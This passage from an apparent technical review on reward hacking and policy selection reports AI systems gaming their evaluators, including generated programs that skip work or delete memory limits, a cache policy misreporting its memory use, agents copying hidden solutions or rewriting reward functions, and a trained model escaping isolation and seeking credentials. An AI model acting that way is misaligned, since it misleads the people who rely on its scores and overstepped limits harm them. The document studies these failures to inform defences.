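With λ = 1.9, the reference policy scores 5, candidate 1 scores 6.2 and candidate 2 scores 3.2, so the selector picks candidate 1. The selected policy is never worse than the reference in true value, because its guaranteed change is at least as good as the reference's, which is 0.

The guarantee applies only if the new policy enters no situation that the reference never enters, since χ² would otherwise be infinite. If tasks never died between two log readings under the reference policy, this condition would exclude policy C, but it would also exclude a good policy that enters new situations. An operator also has to audit a sample of situations to estimate r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some cases a better policy exists but the guarantee never rises above 0, so the rule selects the reference. The largest provable gain also shrinks as the correlation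 weakens. In units of σ_V, it is √χ² times a factor that is 0.67 when r is 0.92 and 0.27 when r is 0.5.

They tested the penalty on five tasks where training on the reward alone gives bad results:

- Traffic is the simulator described above, where the reward is average speed and the true value is based on total commute time.
- In the pandemic task, a policy sets lockdown rules, and the reward omits the political cost of some decisions.
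- In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the reward puts the price of insulin ahead of health.
- In the chat task, a language model learns from a small model of human preferences, while a larger preference model serves as the true value.
- In the tomato task, a robot waters plants but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered.

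The table gives the median true value of the trained policies over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Reward only | Penalty on actions (KL) | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
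| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not done |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The fourth column shows the usual method for training chat models, which penalises the KL divergence, another measure of distance, between the actions of the new and old policies. In the chat task, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations, so only the measure differs. In the glucose task, the two penalties differ greatly. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little but takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. KL is also less sensitive than χ² to rare situations. In the cluster example, candidate 2 has about 25 times candidate 1's χ² but only about six times its KL divergence.

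With the χ² penalty, the trained policy improved on the reference policy in every task, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The tomato robot did slightly better than one trained on true value. The glucose policy closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on true value, and the pandemic policy closed only about 11%. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best in each task, and finding it required the true value. An operator would have to find the strength through audits or rely on the theorem's λ, though χ² penalties did well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions. The experiments also estimated χ² with a neural network, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

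### Rare errors of unlimited size

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews recent mathematical work on when this happens. In that work, El-Mhamdi and others treat the reward as true value plus an error and study how true value changes as selection keeps a smaller top fraction by reward. The answer depends mainly on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If true value has the heavier tail, selecting by reward remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier by comparison, selection becomes useless and then harmful, so stricter selection lowers the average true value.

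For example, the true values in a large pool of policies might follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. One reward has a lasting error for every policy, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. Another is exact for 999 policies in 1,000 and at least 100 too high for the rest. Its error is at least 1,000 for a tenth of those, at least 10,000 for a hundredth, and so on. Both rewards' errors are independent of true value. The table shows the average true value of the selected policies.

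| Share kept, by highest reward | Bell-curve errors everywhere | Rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Top 0.01% | 18.4 | 10.0 |

The second reward works better than the first when selection is mild. When selection is strict, it does no better than picking a policy at random, because every policy near the top got its high score from error in the reward.

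When the reward's errors are unrelated to true value, a policy with higher true value is always more likely to be kept, so the average true value of kept policies cannot fall below that of a random draw. It can fall below only if the reward tends to overrate harmful policies. Policy C is an example because the failures missing from its log both inflate its reward and lower its true value. El-Mhamdi and others show that in some cases the expected true value decreases without limit.

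Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation. They argue that nobody can write down the true objective, and therefore nobody can know the error's tail or find the breaking point in advance. They also argue that the harmful case is a plausible default. The paper does not prove this conclusion, because the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions and it does not measure the tail of any real reward. In a narrow service the error often has a ceiling, since the number of failures missing from a log can't exceed the number of tasks. Auditors can also score a policy without a formula for the objective.

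The argument still gives an operator a reason to keep the list of candidate policies short. If four policies are drawn at random from this pool, the chance that any has a large error is 0.4%. Among 10,000, at least one almost certainly does, and a policy with a large error wins. Auditing 100 random policies would find no large error 90% of the time, so an operator learns far more by auditing the winner.

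### A capable optimiser and a short description

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger claim than the same team's three-state example of treating means as ends. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed reward based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants.

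One illustration is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one change accepted. The designer could forbid this trick once someone noticed it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

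In the model, the designer fixes the reward first. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. Catastrophe means a true value below a threshold, which lies between the result of acting without any information and the much worse result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary reward. To stay above the threshold, the reward must contain at least

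(1/p) × d bits

of information about the true value. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The number d measures how far the threshold is from what an arbitrary reward achieves, and it increases as good outcomes become rarer.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose one outcome in 100 is good and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A designer who identifies 1,000 good outcomes will almost certainly find that none of them is attainable. The agent then picks among outcomes that the reward gives no information about, 99% of which are bad. For an even chance that at least one is attainable, the designer would have to identify about 693,000 good outcomes.

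The theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. Operators' preferences usually have more structure. For example, someone who dislikes nine failures will dislike ten. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, with independence only between groups. They argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If they are attainable in different ones, p can rise quickly. If each of 1,000 outcomes in a group independently has a 0.1% chance of being attainable, the group contains an attainable outcome 63% of the time. An operator who cares only about savings and failures has a few groups that are attainable almost everywhere, so the theorem requires only a few bits.

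With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary reward achieving about 0.01, and p at one in a million, d is 2.3 and the minimum description length is about 290 kilobytes. At one in a billion it is about 290 megabytes, still a manageable file. The bound becomes prohibitive only for much larger values of d or much smaller values of p. Marklund and colleagues suggest, as rough guesses, that describing one acceptable future for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of them. Because the formula gives only a minimum, a small result does not show that a short description is safe.

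The same paper also proves that limited optimisation can help, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a random mix of the policies that are best without any information. It then maximises λ times the reward minus the KL divergence from that mix, so a small λ keeps it close to the starting point. For any amount of information above zero, there is a reward containing at most that much information, and a λ, with which the agent does better than the starting point, provided that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof covers finite sets of policies and outcomes. It shows that a suitable reward and λ exist, but not whether a particular operator's reward is suitable, how to find λ, or how large the gain would be. An operator can fill part of this gap by estimating the correlation under a reference policy and calculating a penalty from it.

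The theorem also assumes that the reward never changes after the agent starts learning. It does not cover a designer who watches the agent and corrects the reward along the way, an approach Marklund and colleagues name as a possible remedy.

### The policy cliff

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that a slight change in the reward can change which policy is best. If two policies tie for the highest reward, adding a tiny amount to one makes it the only best policy. For agents that act over many steps, Xu proves that when several actions tie for best in some situation, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the agent switch from one to another.

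The highest achievable total reward does not jump in this way. If the reward at each step changes by at most ε, the highest total changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ = 0.9, a change of at most 0.01 per step moves the highest total by at most 0.1. An operator who watches only the total reward could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

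Suppose a packing policy E frees 18 machines and causes eight failures, three of which are logged. Its reward is 18 − 6 = 12, the same as B's, but its true value is 18 − 16 = 2. If a selector is running B and someone adds 0.01 to E's reward for a minor convenience, the selector switches to E and the operator loses 10. By the formula for the loss, this is the difference between the two policies' divergences. The extra 0.01 triggered the switch, but the size of the loss came from an error already in the reward. If the two policies had equal divergences, the operator would have lost almost nothing by switching.

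A small change in the reward can cause an abrupt change in policy only when the best actions are tied or nearly tied. Xu also proves that the policy changes smoothly when the best action in every situation is unique and stays unique for all slightly different rewards. For a short list of policies, an operator can calculate how much the rewards can change without changing the choice. B leads A by 4, so B stays first if each reward changes by less than 2.

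Xu uses the theorem to explain failures in language models trained by reinforcement learning. If the reward counts only the final answer, an honest solution and a guess with invented reasoning can tie, and small details of training decide which one the model learns. This is plausible, but the theorem is about policies that maximise the reward exactly, and trained models don't. Ties can also be useful, because a small bonus for the right format or a small penalty for length can steer a model among answers that the main reward scores equally. A small penalty on E would likewise be enough to bring back B.

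According to Xu, a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, removes the jump but makes behaviour more random. One common form runs each policy with a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where a larger τ means more randomness. With τ = 1 and only B and E to choose from, raising E's reward from 12 to 12.01 increases its share from 50% to 50.25%. When the choice is among A, B and C, the same rule runs C 98% of the time, because C's lead comes from the missing failures, not from a tie.

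## What happens when the search for high reward gets stronger?

A search gets stronger when it tries more candidates or when each candidate becomes more capable. Either change makes the search more likely to find an exploit, a policy that earns its high reward through a gap in the measurements. If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being an exploit that outscores every non-exploit, the probability that a hundred candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The selector would then run an exploit, because it runs only the top candidate.

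A longer list also contains better honest policies. Suppose the honest policies' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, the reward measures them exactly, and every exploit has a true value of 4.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit | Average true value of the best policy if none is an exploit | Average true value of the selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
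| 1 | 1% | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 21.7 | 4.0 |

The operator does best here with about a dozen candidates. With a hundred, the selected policy is worse on average than one picked at random. If exploits were ten times rarer, the best number of candidates would be about 75. The calculation treats candidates as independent draws, which is reasonable for a list that engineers write in advance but not for a search that builds new candidates from the best earlier ones.

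### Larger networks and nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used their nine deliberately faulty rewards to test the effect of capability. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning in four simulators, covering road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they varied the network's size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 and scored the trained policies by a true value not used in training.

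| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Did true value fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on harsh acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
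| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

True value fell in five cases. In four of them, it dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. The reward rose quickly at the same point, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen an improvement.

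In the clearest case, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. Most of the cars follow a model of human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The network controls the acceleration of a few automated cars, based on the positions and speeds of each automated car and the cars just ahead of and behind it. The operator wants short commutes, but the reward is average speed.

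Small networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp so that they never merged. Highway cars no longer had to make room, and because they greatly outnumbered the ramp cars, average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the people in the automated cars were stuck.

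Stopping a car on the ramp can raise average speed while lengthening the average commute, as a made-up example shows. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 10 kilometres to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 50 kilometres an hour and arrive in 12 minutes. If it stops, the others travel at 60 and arrive in 10 minutes. Average speed rises from 50 to 54, but if the stopped car waits an hour before driving on at 60, the average commute rises from 12 minutes to 16. Speed can't fall below zero, so a stopped car lowers the average speed by a limited amount, but its commute keeps growing for as long as it waits.

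In the epidemic simulator, a policy tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The reward measured these two things, so this policy did better on reward. It scored worse on true value, which accounts for the resentment people may feel toward restrictions when they see few signs of infection. How bad the result is depends on how much weight the operator gives that resentment.

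In the insulin case, the change was gradual. The reward was a medical index of risk, and the true value was the patient's total cost for insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin, which raised the total cost. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose task reverses the roles, with cost as the reward and the risk index as the true value.

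Four of the rewards did no harm as networks grew. With the shooting penalty, agents in Riverraid earned reward by staying alive and firing as little as possible, while the true value was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints, so both measures rose together. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game ran on, and so earned a high reward without playing. Another of the four, which underweighted smooth movement, did cause harm when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer. Both measures rose at first, and then true value fell while the reward kept rising.

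Other kinds of capability sometimes lowered true value without raising the reward. In traffic, finer control of acceleration left the reward roughly constant and reduced true value. In the epidemic, more testing gave the policy better information, but its reward stayed similar and its true value fell slightly.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the reward and the true value were unrelated. Across 30 runs of each policy, the two were usually strongly correlated, even where true value fell. The exception was average speed at the merge, which was negatively correlated with true value. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on a positive correlation for the same proxy, but theirs comes from a reference policy that imitates human drivers, so the sign can depend on whose driving produced the data.

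The nine rewards were deliberately faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The study shows that a flaw can stay harmless until a more capable policy exploits it, and that the harm may not be predictable from steady earlier trends. For this reason, the team also proposed a test for detecting aberrant policies.

### What later work changed

Researchers have reused these simulators many times, mostly to test remedies such as Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the merge and epidemic simulators. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, confirm that a hand-written reward can produce very poor policies in these tasks. They add that correcting the reward for only a few transitions (steps from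 one situation to the next) may be enough to recover good behaviour. In the merge case, for example, the problem comes from the steps in which a car stands still on the ramp.

A more capable policy can also be less inclined to exploit a flaw, because it has a better chance of earning the reward by solving the task properly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies small language models that exploited a flaw, switched to solving tasks properly, and then returned to the exploit. With easier tasks, one model kept solving them properly, while a weaker one still went back. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training update, and the exploit returned sooner when the limit was lower. They conclude that the return depends on how much reward solving tasks properly earns compared with the exploit. If they are right, a stronger model could do better on tasks it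 can solve and worse on tasks beyond its ability.

The sudden changes may also be more predictable than they first looked. *SimHack* (2026) is an attempt to predict, before training begins, when detectable reward hacking will start.

### Programs that language models write

A language model can produce many candidate policies quickly, each in the form of a program. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, describe the usual loop, which AlphaEvolve also follows:

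1. The system gives a language model the problem, the relevant code and some earlier programs.
2. The model writes a new program or edits an old one.
3. An evaluator runs the program on a fixed set of workloads, usually in a simulator, and computes a score.
4. The system stores the program with its score and chooses which programs to include in the next prompt.

The loop repeats until someone is satisfied or the budget runs out. Cheng and colleagues ran three open-source versions of it, each with two language models, on ten problems from computer systems research. Each search made 100 proposals, took at most about eight hours and cost at most $30, not counting the hours or days that researchers spent preparing the prompt and the evaluator.

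The gains were substantial on some problems. Averaged over three runs, the best of the six combinations beat the human-designed baseline on eight of the ten problems. Picking the best of six overstates the gains a little, because the top result is likely to be partly luck. One problem was to spread the parts of a large AI model evenly across processors. A generated program spread them as evenly as a company's private version did, but took 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

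Another task was to run jobs cheaply on spot machines, which a cloud provider sells at a discount of 60 to 90% and can take back at any time. The best published policy took every available spot machine, so it often switched machines after making little progress. The generated policy kept a record of how long spot machines lasted and sometimes waited for a more stable one. It met every deadline, as the evaluator required, and saved 6% more on average.

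The same experiments also produced exploits. Nobody had planted the flaws behind them.

| Problem | What a high-scoring program did |
|---|---|
| Spread an AI model's parts across processors | Gave zero weight to 97% of the parts, so the rest were easy to balance |
| Send data to several clouds at low cost | Left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% |
| Place AI models on graphics processors | Deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on |
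| Coordinate several language-model agents | Skipped a stage of the evaluation |

The exploits became more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of editing a marked part of it. When it could edit only the marked part, the memory limit could sit outside that part, where the model couldn't change it. Letting the model rewrite the whole file makes more programs possible, including more that reach the score without doing the job.

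A program can also fit its test too closely without breaking any rule. When the team scored spot-machine policies on only one pattern of availability, the highest-scoring policies did worse on other patterns. More varied test data reduced this problem.

Cheng and colleagues say the method works best when the change involves a small, separate piece of code, when the evaluator can rank programs reliably, and when each evaluation uses few resources. Low resource use makes a strong search practical, but whether that search is useful depends on how reliably the evaluator ranks programs.

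### Cache policies that misreported their memory

An eviction policy decides what a cache should remove when it is full. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) ran 17 existing policies on 106 recorded workloads. No policy was best on even half of them, so it makes sense to search for one that suits a particular workload. They then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write new policies for a cache simulator, and scored these on ten of the workloads. The baseline was FIFO (first in, first out), which removes whatever has been in the cache longest.

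The simple version of the loop ran for fifty rounds. Each policy stores information about every object in the cache, such as how often users have requested it, and must report how many bytes this information takes. The simulator uses the reported figure to decide whether another object will fit. Several candidates, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulator therefore admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the hit rate (the share of requests the cache can answer). The paper's appendix, however, describes the fault in all fifty candidates.

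The advantage shrinks as objects get larger. Suppose the cache holds a million bytes and each object is 100 bytes. With honest reporting, each object takes 140 bytes and about 7,100 fit. With the false figure, each appears to take 116 bytes and about 8,600 fit, which is 21% more. If the objects are 4,096 bytes each, the same false figure admits only 0.6% more.

After the team corrected the reports by hand and rescored the policies, the best one still beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%, comparable to several human-designed policies. The appendix gives a range of 3% to 5.1% for the uncorrected scores. The two ranges don't appear to measure the same thing, so we can't subtract one from the other to find how much the false reports contributed.

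In another test, the same model worked as a coding agent that could read and edit the simulator's code, run commands and request a score any number of times. It produced ten policies, each of which took 11 to 28 minutes and cost about $3.20. None of them exploited the memory reports, but four changed internal counters that policies are only allowed to read. One tried to release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. The evaluator did not detect this because its workloads never used the function that contained the error.

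The agent's best policies beat FIFO by 0.2% to 23% according to the main text, but by 36.4% to 46.8% according to the evaluator's scores in the appendix. Dwivedula and colleagues count the altered counters as violations of the simulator's rules, but do not show that the changes raised the score. Their evidence suggests that a more capable policy writer finds better policies and may avoid one fault while making others, so they then restrict what the model can write.

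### How selection multiplies an exploit

An exploit's share of the candidates can grow when a search loop builds on high scorers, whereas in a list of independent candidates it is one entry among many. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, rechecked 600 search runs covering five tasks and three versions of the loop. Each pairing of a task and a version had 40 runs of 200 proposals, or 8,000 proposals. For comparison, the team had the same language model write 8,000 programs for each task without seeing any earlier attempts.

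One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. Under one version of the loop, the best program scored five times as high as the best independent program by scheduling only 3 of the transactions. The evaluator did not check that all 300 were included. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the exploit's score.

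The team then reran the leading programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction. The lead fell from 5.06 times the independent baseline to 1.02 times. On a task of sending data between clouds, the simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program supplied, so false data produced a low cost. Removing a winner of this kind reduced another lead from 1.08 to 1.05. Evaluators for three of the five tasks accepted programs that skipped most of the work. The other two tasks were geometry problems whose evaluators checked the output, and the audit found no such winners there.

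The usual comparison also gives the loop more computing. The loop's prompts include earlier programs, so each proposal uses about six times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as an independent attempt. When both methods used the same number of tokens and the exploits were removed, the loop beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings. The other three pairings, where it led by 23 to 28%, were all on one geometry problem in which improving a good answer kept raising the score. These margins may understate the loop's advantage, because its scores were still rising when the comparison stopped.

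The audit's results mean that part of the apparent benefit of a stronger search can come from exploits and extra computing. The audit compares one way of generating programs with another, so it does not test the gains over human designs that Cheng and colleagues reported.

Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, survey such methods across hardware design, software and cluster operation. They treat every score as a proxy because it comes from visible tests, a simulator or a recorded trace. A program that scores well can therefore break a requirement or cost more when it runs live. For work such as scheduling jobs on a cluster, they find that the size of the reported gain depends on the baseline, the workload, and whether the test was run in a simulator, on a real cluster or in production. Some gains do persist in production, such as those from AlphaEvolve's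 scheduling rule for Borg.

Suppose the winning candidate improves a service by 6% if its reward is genuine, but makes the service 50% worse if it is an undetected exploit. Using it improves the service on average only if the chance that it is an undetected exploit is below 6/56, or about 11%. Under the figures at the start of this section, that chance exceeds 11% once an unaudited search reaches twelve candidates. The systems researchers searched far more candidates than that, but they also read the winning programs and corrected the evaluators when they found faults.

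### Agents that train on tests

A language-model agent takes many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Developers often train agents on programming tasks, where the reward depends on whether the finished code passes automatic tests. The tests are a proxy for the working code that developers want. An agent may pass the tests by changing them or by finding the answer in the files.

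In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic trained a model in programming environments that contained known flaws of this kind, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). The model learned to exploit them. In simulated cybersecurity tests it also did more serious things, such as escaping from an isolated area and trying to obtain login credentials. The researchers had set up the flaws to study this behaviour, so, as Exame points out, the result does not mean that agents in ordinary use are looking for ways to cheat.

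*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) also uses deliberately flawed tasks. The researchers first gave a small open model "character training" intended to instil good conduct, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it could cheat on. They tested it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the cheating.

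Developers have also found flaws they did not plant. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), agents copied reference solutions left in the environment. One agent looked up the official fix in the project's version history and made the same change. Others copied finished code from a build folder or a parallel source folder. The trained models also did this in tests, so it could have inflated their reported ability as well as the training reward.

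*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the largest clean-up. Its developers checked their environments before training, but increasingly capable agents tested them harder during the run. In that time the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code, an average of about 2.7 per collection. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another contained the official solution in its version history. Some fixes corrected ordinary defects, such as tasks with empty instructions, so 305 is not a count of exploits.

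*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments. The developers then used a separate agent to look for weaknesses in each environment and fixed the ones it found, repeating this until it found none. This check is limited by the separate agent's ability, since a more capable trained agent might still find a weakness it missed.

These reports are good evidence that flaws arise in ordinary work and that agents find them, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the excerpts rarely give the total number of attempts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak positive signal, based on two studies. One of them, by Denison and others, trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote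 their own reward function in new tasks. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, under training conditions that may not arise naturally, but further training did not eliminate it. Even a rate that low can matter in a large search. If the rate were 0.5% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one case.

### Copying the agents that earn the most

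A developer can also select whole agents, copying the ones that do well and dropping the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model. In each generation, every copy of an agent chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that chose the rewarded action produces a fixed number of new copies, and the others produce none.

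Suppose a successful copy leaves three, and the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. If a share p of the copies chooses the task, the long-run growth per generation is

3 × p^0.8 × (1 − p)^0.2

The table compares this with growth in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, that always rewards the task.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Growth in the sandbox | Long-run growth in the mixed environment |
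|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | Dies out |
| 90% | 2.70 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

In the sandbox, agents that pursue only the task grow fastest. If they start equal in number to a group that splits 80 to 20 between task and conduct, they make up 90% of the combined population after ten generations. In the mixed environment, the task-only agents die out the first time conduct is rewarded. The 80–20 group grows fastest there, even though each copy succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always chooses the task.

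An operator who runs one winning policy on every machine takes a similar shared risk, because a condition that the policy handles badly affects all the machines at once. The model's result depends on the risk being shared. Brennan and colleagues note that the best split can change if copies face different conditions or a wrong choice is not fatal.

Adding conduct to the reward with a fixed weight does not fully solve the problem. In this version of the model, the agent scores both actions and chooses the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(c − v)), where v is the weighted value of the task and c is the weighted value of good conduct. If c is 4, the agent chooses the task 12% of the time when v is 2 and 98% of the time when v is 8. If the task is valuable enough, the agent will therefore usually break the rule, even in situations where people would never reward breaking it.

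An agent can instead learn the balance by counting which action earned a reward in each kind of situation. Suppose it starts with one imaginary success for each action, then sees 50 cases in which people rewarded only conduct. It will choose the task with probability 1/52, or 2%. Fifty more cases in a sandbox that rewards only the task raise this to 51/102, or 50%. After 500 cases with people, the same sandbox training would raise it only to 51/552, or 9%. Brennan and colleagues show that longer experience is harder to reverse in this way, although violations can become more common well before the agent favors the task. An agent that forgets old cases is less protected against this reversal.

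These results come from equations and experiments with small neural networks, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism governs deployed language models. They open with the July 2026 case in which agents under evaluation attacked an outside company, while much of the agents' activity concerned the system that scored them. However, they say the case does not establish how the agents came to behave that way.

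## Why does a selection that was right become wrong over time?

Even if an operator compares policies carefully and picks the best one, it can be the wrong policy a year later. The cause is drift, a change over time in the environment, the measurements, the policy or the objective. A selector can respond to drift that lowers the reward, but some drift leaves the reward unchanged or raises it while the service gets worse.

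### Five sources of drift

A selection that was right can become wrong when the workload changes. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated autoscalers, programs that decide how many copies of a service to run. It compared the standard Kubernetes rule, which aims to keep processor use at 70%, with six kinds of reinforcement-learning agent, all trained on a single traffic pattern. A violation was a 15-second step in which the service was too slow or returned too many errors. The rule had no violations on steady traffic, but when traffic came in bursts it had 30 in a simulated hour and fell from first place to fifth on this measure. An agent trained with a method called PPO averaged 13.7 violations on the bursts but cost 24% more to run. The rule was the cheapest workable option on every pattern, so whether an operator should switch depends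 on how much a violation matters.

*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) predicts that learned policies lose more than simple baselines when conditions change. The autoscaling results are mixed. The best agents lost less than the rule on bursty traffic, but two of the six kinds of agent failed on every traffic pattern except steady.

The measurements can change while the service stays the same. Suppose the log at first records all nine of packing policy C's failures, so C has a reward of 4 and ranks last. Then a software update changes the error name for six of those failures, and the log no longer records them. C's reward rises to 16 and C overtakes B, although neither policy behaves differently. Correcting the log later would make C's reward fall by 12, which could look like a sudden fault in the service.

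A policy that keeps learning can become a different policy under the same name. If B packs slightly tighter after every week with no extra failures in the log, it can end up behaving like C. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and that the model received no penalty for code it did not write. Composer therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The company noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Continued training also brought gains. By the company's own figures, users in live tests kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent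 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

A policy's actions can also change the data used to judge it. A lender sees repayments only from the people it lends to, so a policy that stops lending to one group stops producing evidence about that group. When training Composer, Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

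In a made-up example, a model succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, earning 1 for each success and −1 for each failure, so its average reward is 0.6. If it makes broken calls on 15 of the 20 tasks it would have failed, and those 15 are left out of the average, its reward rises to (80 − 5)/85 = 0.88, but users gain nothing. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. According to AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), the case is notable because the model exploited the reward in production, whereas most documented cases come from simulations.

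Finally, the operator's objective can change while the reward formula stays the same. Suppose the cluster starts to host payment services, and a failure now costs the operator as much as 8 machines instead of 2. A is now better for the operator than B, as in the earlier example of a wrong weight, but the reward still subtracts 2 per failure and ranks B first.

### When the reward shows the fall

Suppose policy B earns a reward of 12 a day for 300 days, then 6 a day after the workload changes. Policy A would earn 8 a day throughout, and the selector estimates this accurately. The selector should switch to A as soon as the workload changes, but when it does depends on how it averages B's past rewards.

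With a plain average of all B's history, the estimate after n days at the lower level is

(300 × 12 + n × 6)/(300 + n)

This equals 8 when n = 600, so the selector keeps running B for about 600 days after the change and loses about 1,200 in reward. The delay is the length of the old history times B's old lead over A, divided by B's new shortfall, or 300 × 4/2. If B had run well for 900 days before the change, the selector would take 1,800 days to react.

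A selector can instead keep a running average like Autopilot's, here with a weight of 0.1 on the newest day. After n days the estimate is

6 + 6 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate is 8.09 after 10 days and 7.88 after 11, so the selector switches after 11 days and loses 22. The length of the earlier history no longer matters because the estimate had already settled at 12.

Fast forgetting makes the estimate noisier, because the estimate then relies on fewer readings. Suppose chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 to each daily reading. The table shows the delay before switching, ignoring noise, and the typical error in the estimate. The last column shows how often B would wrongly look worse than its rival, as a share of days, in a different case where B stays at 12 and the rival is known to be worth 11.

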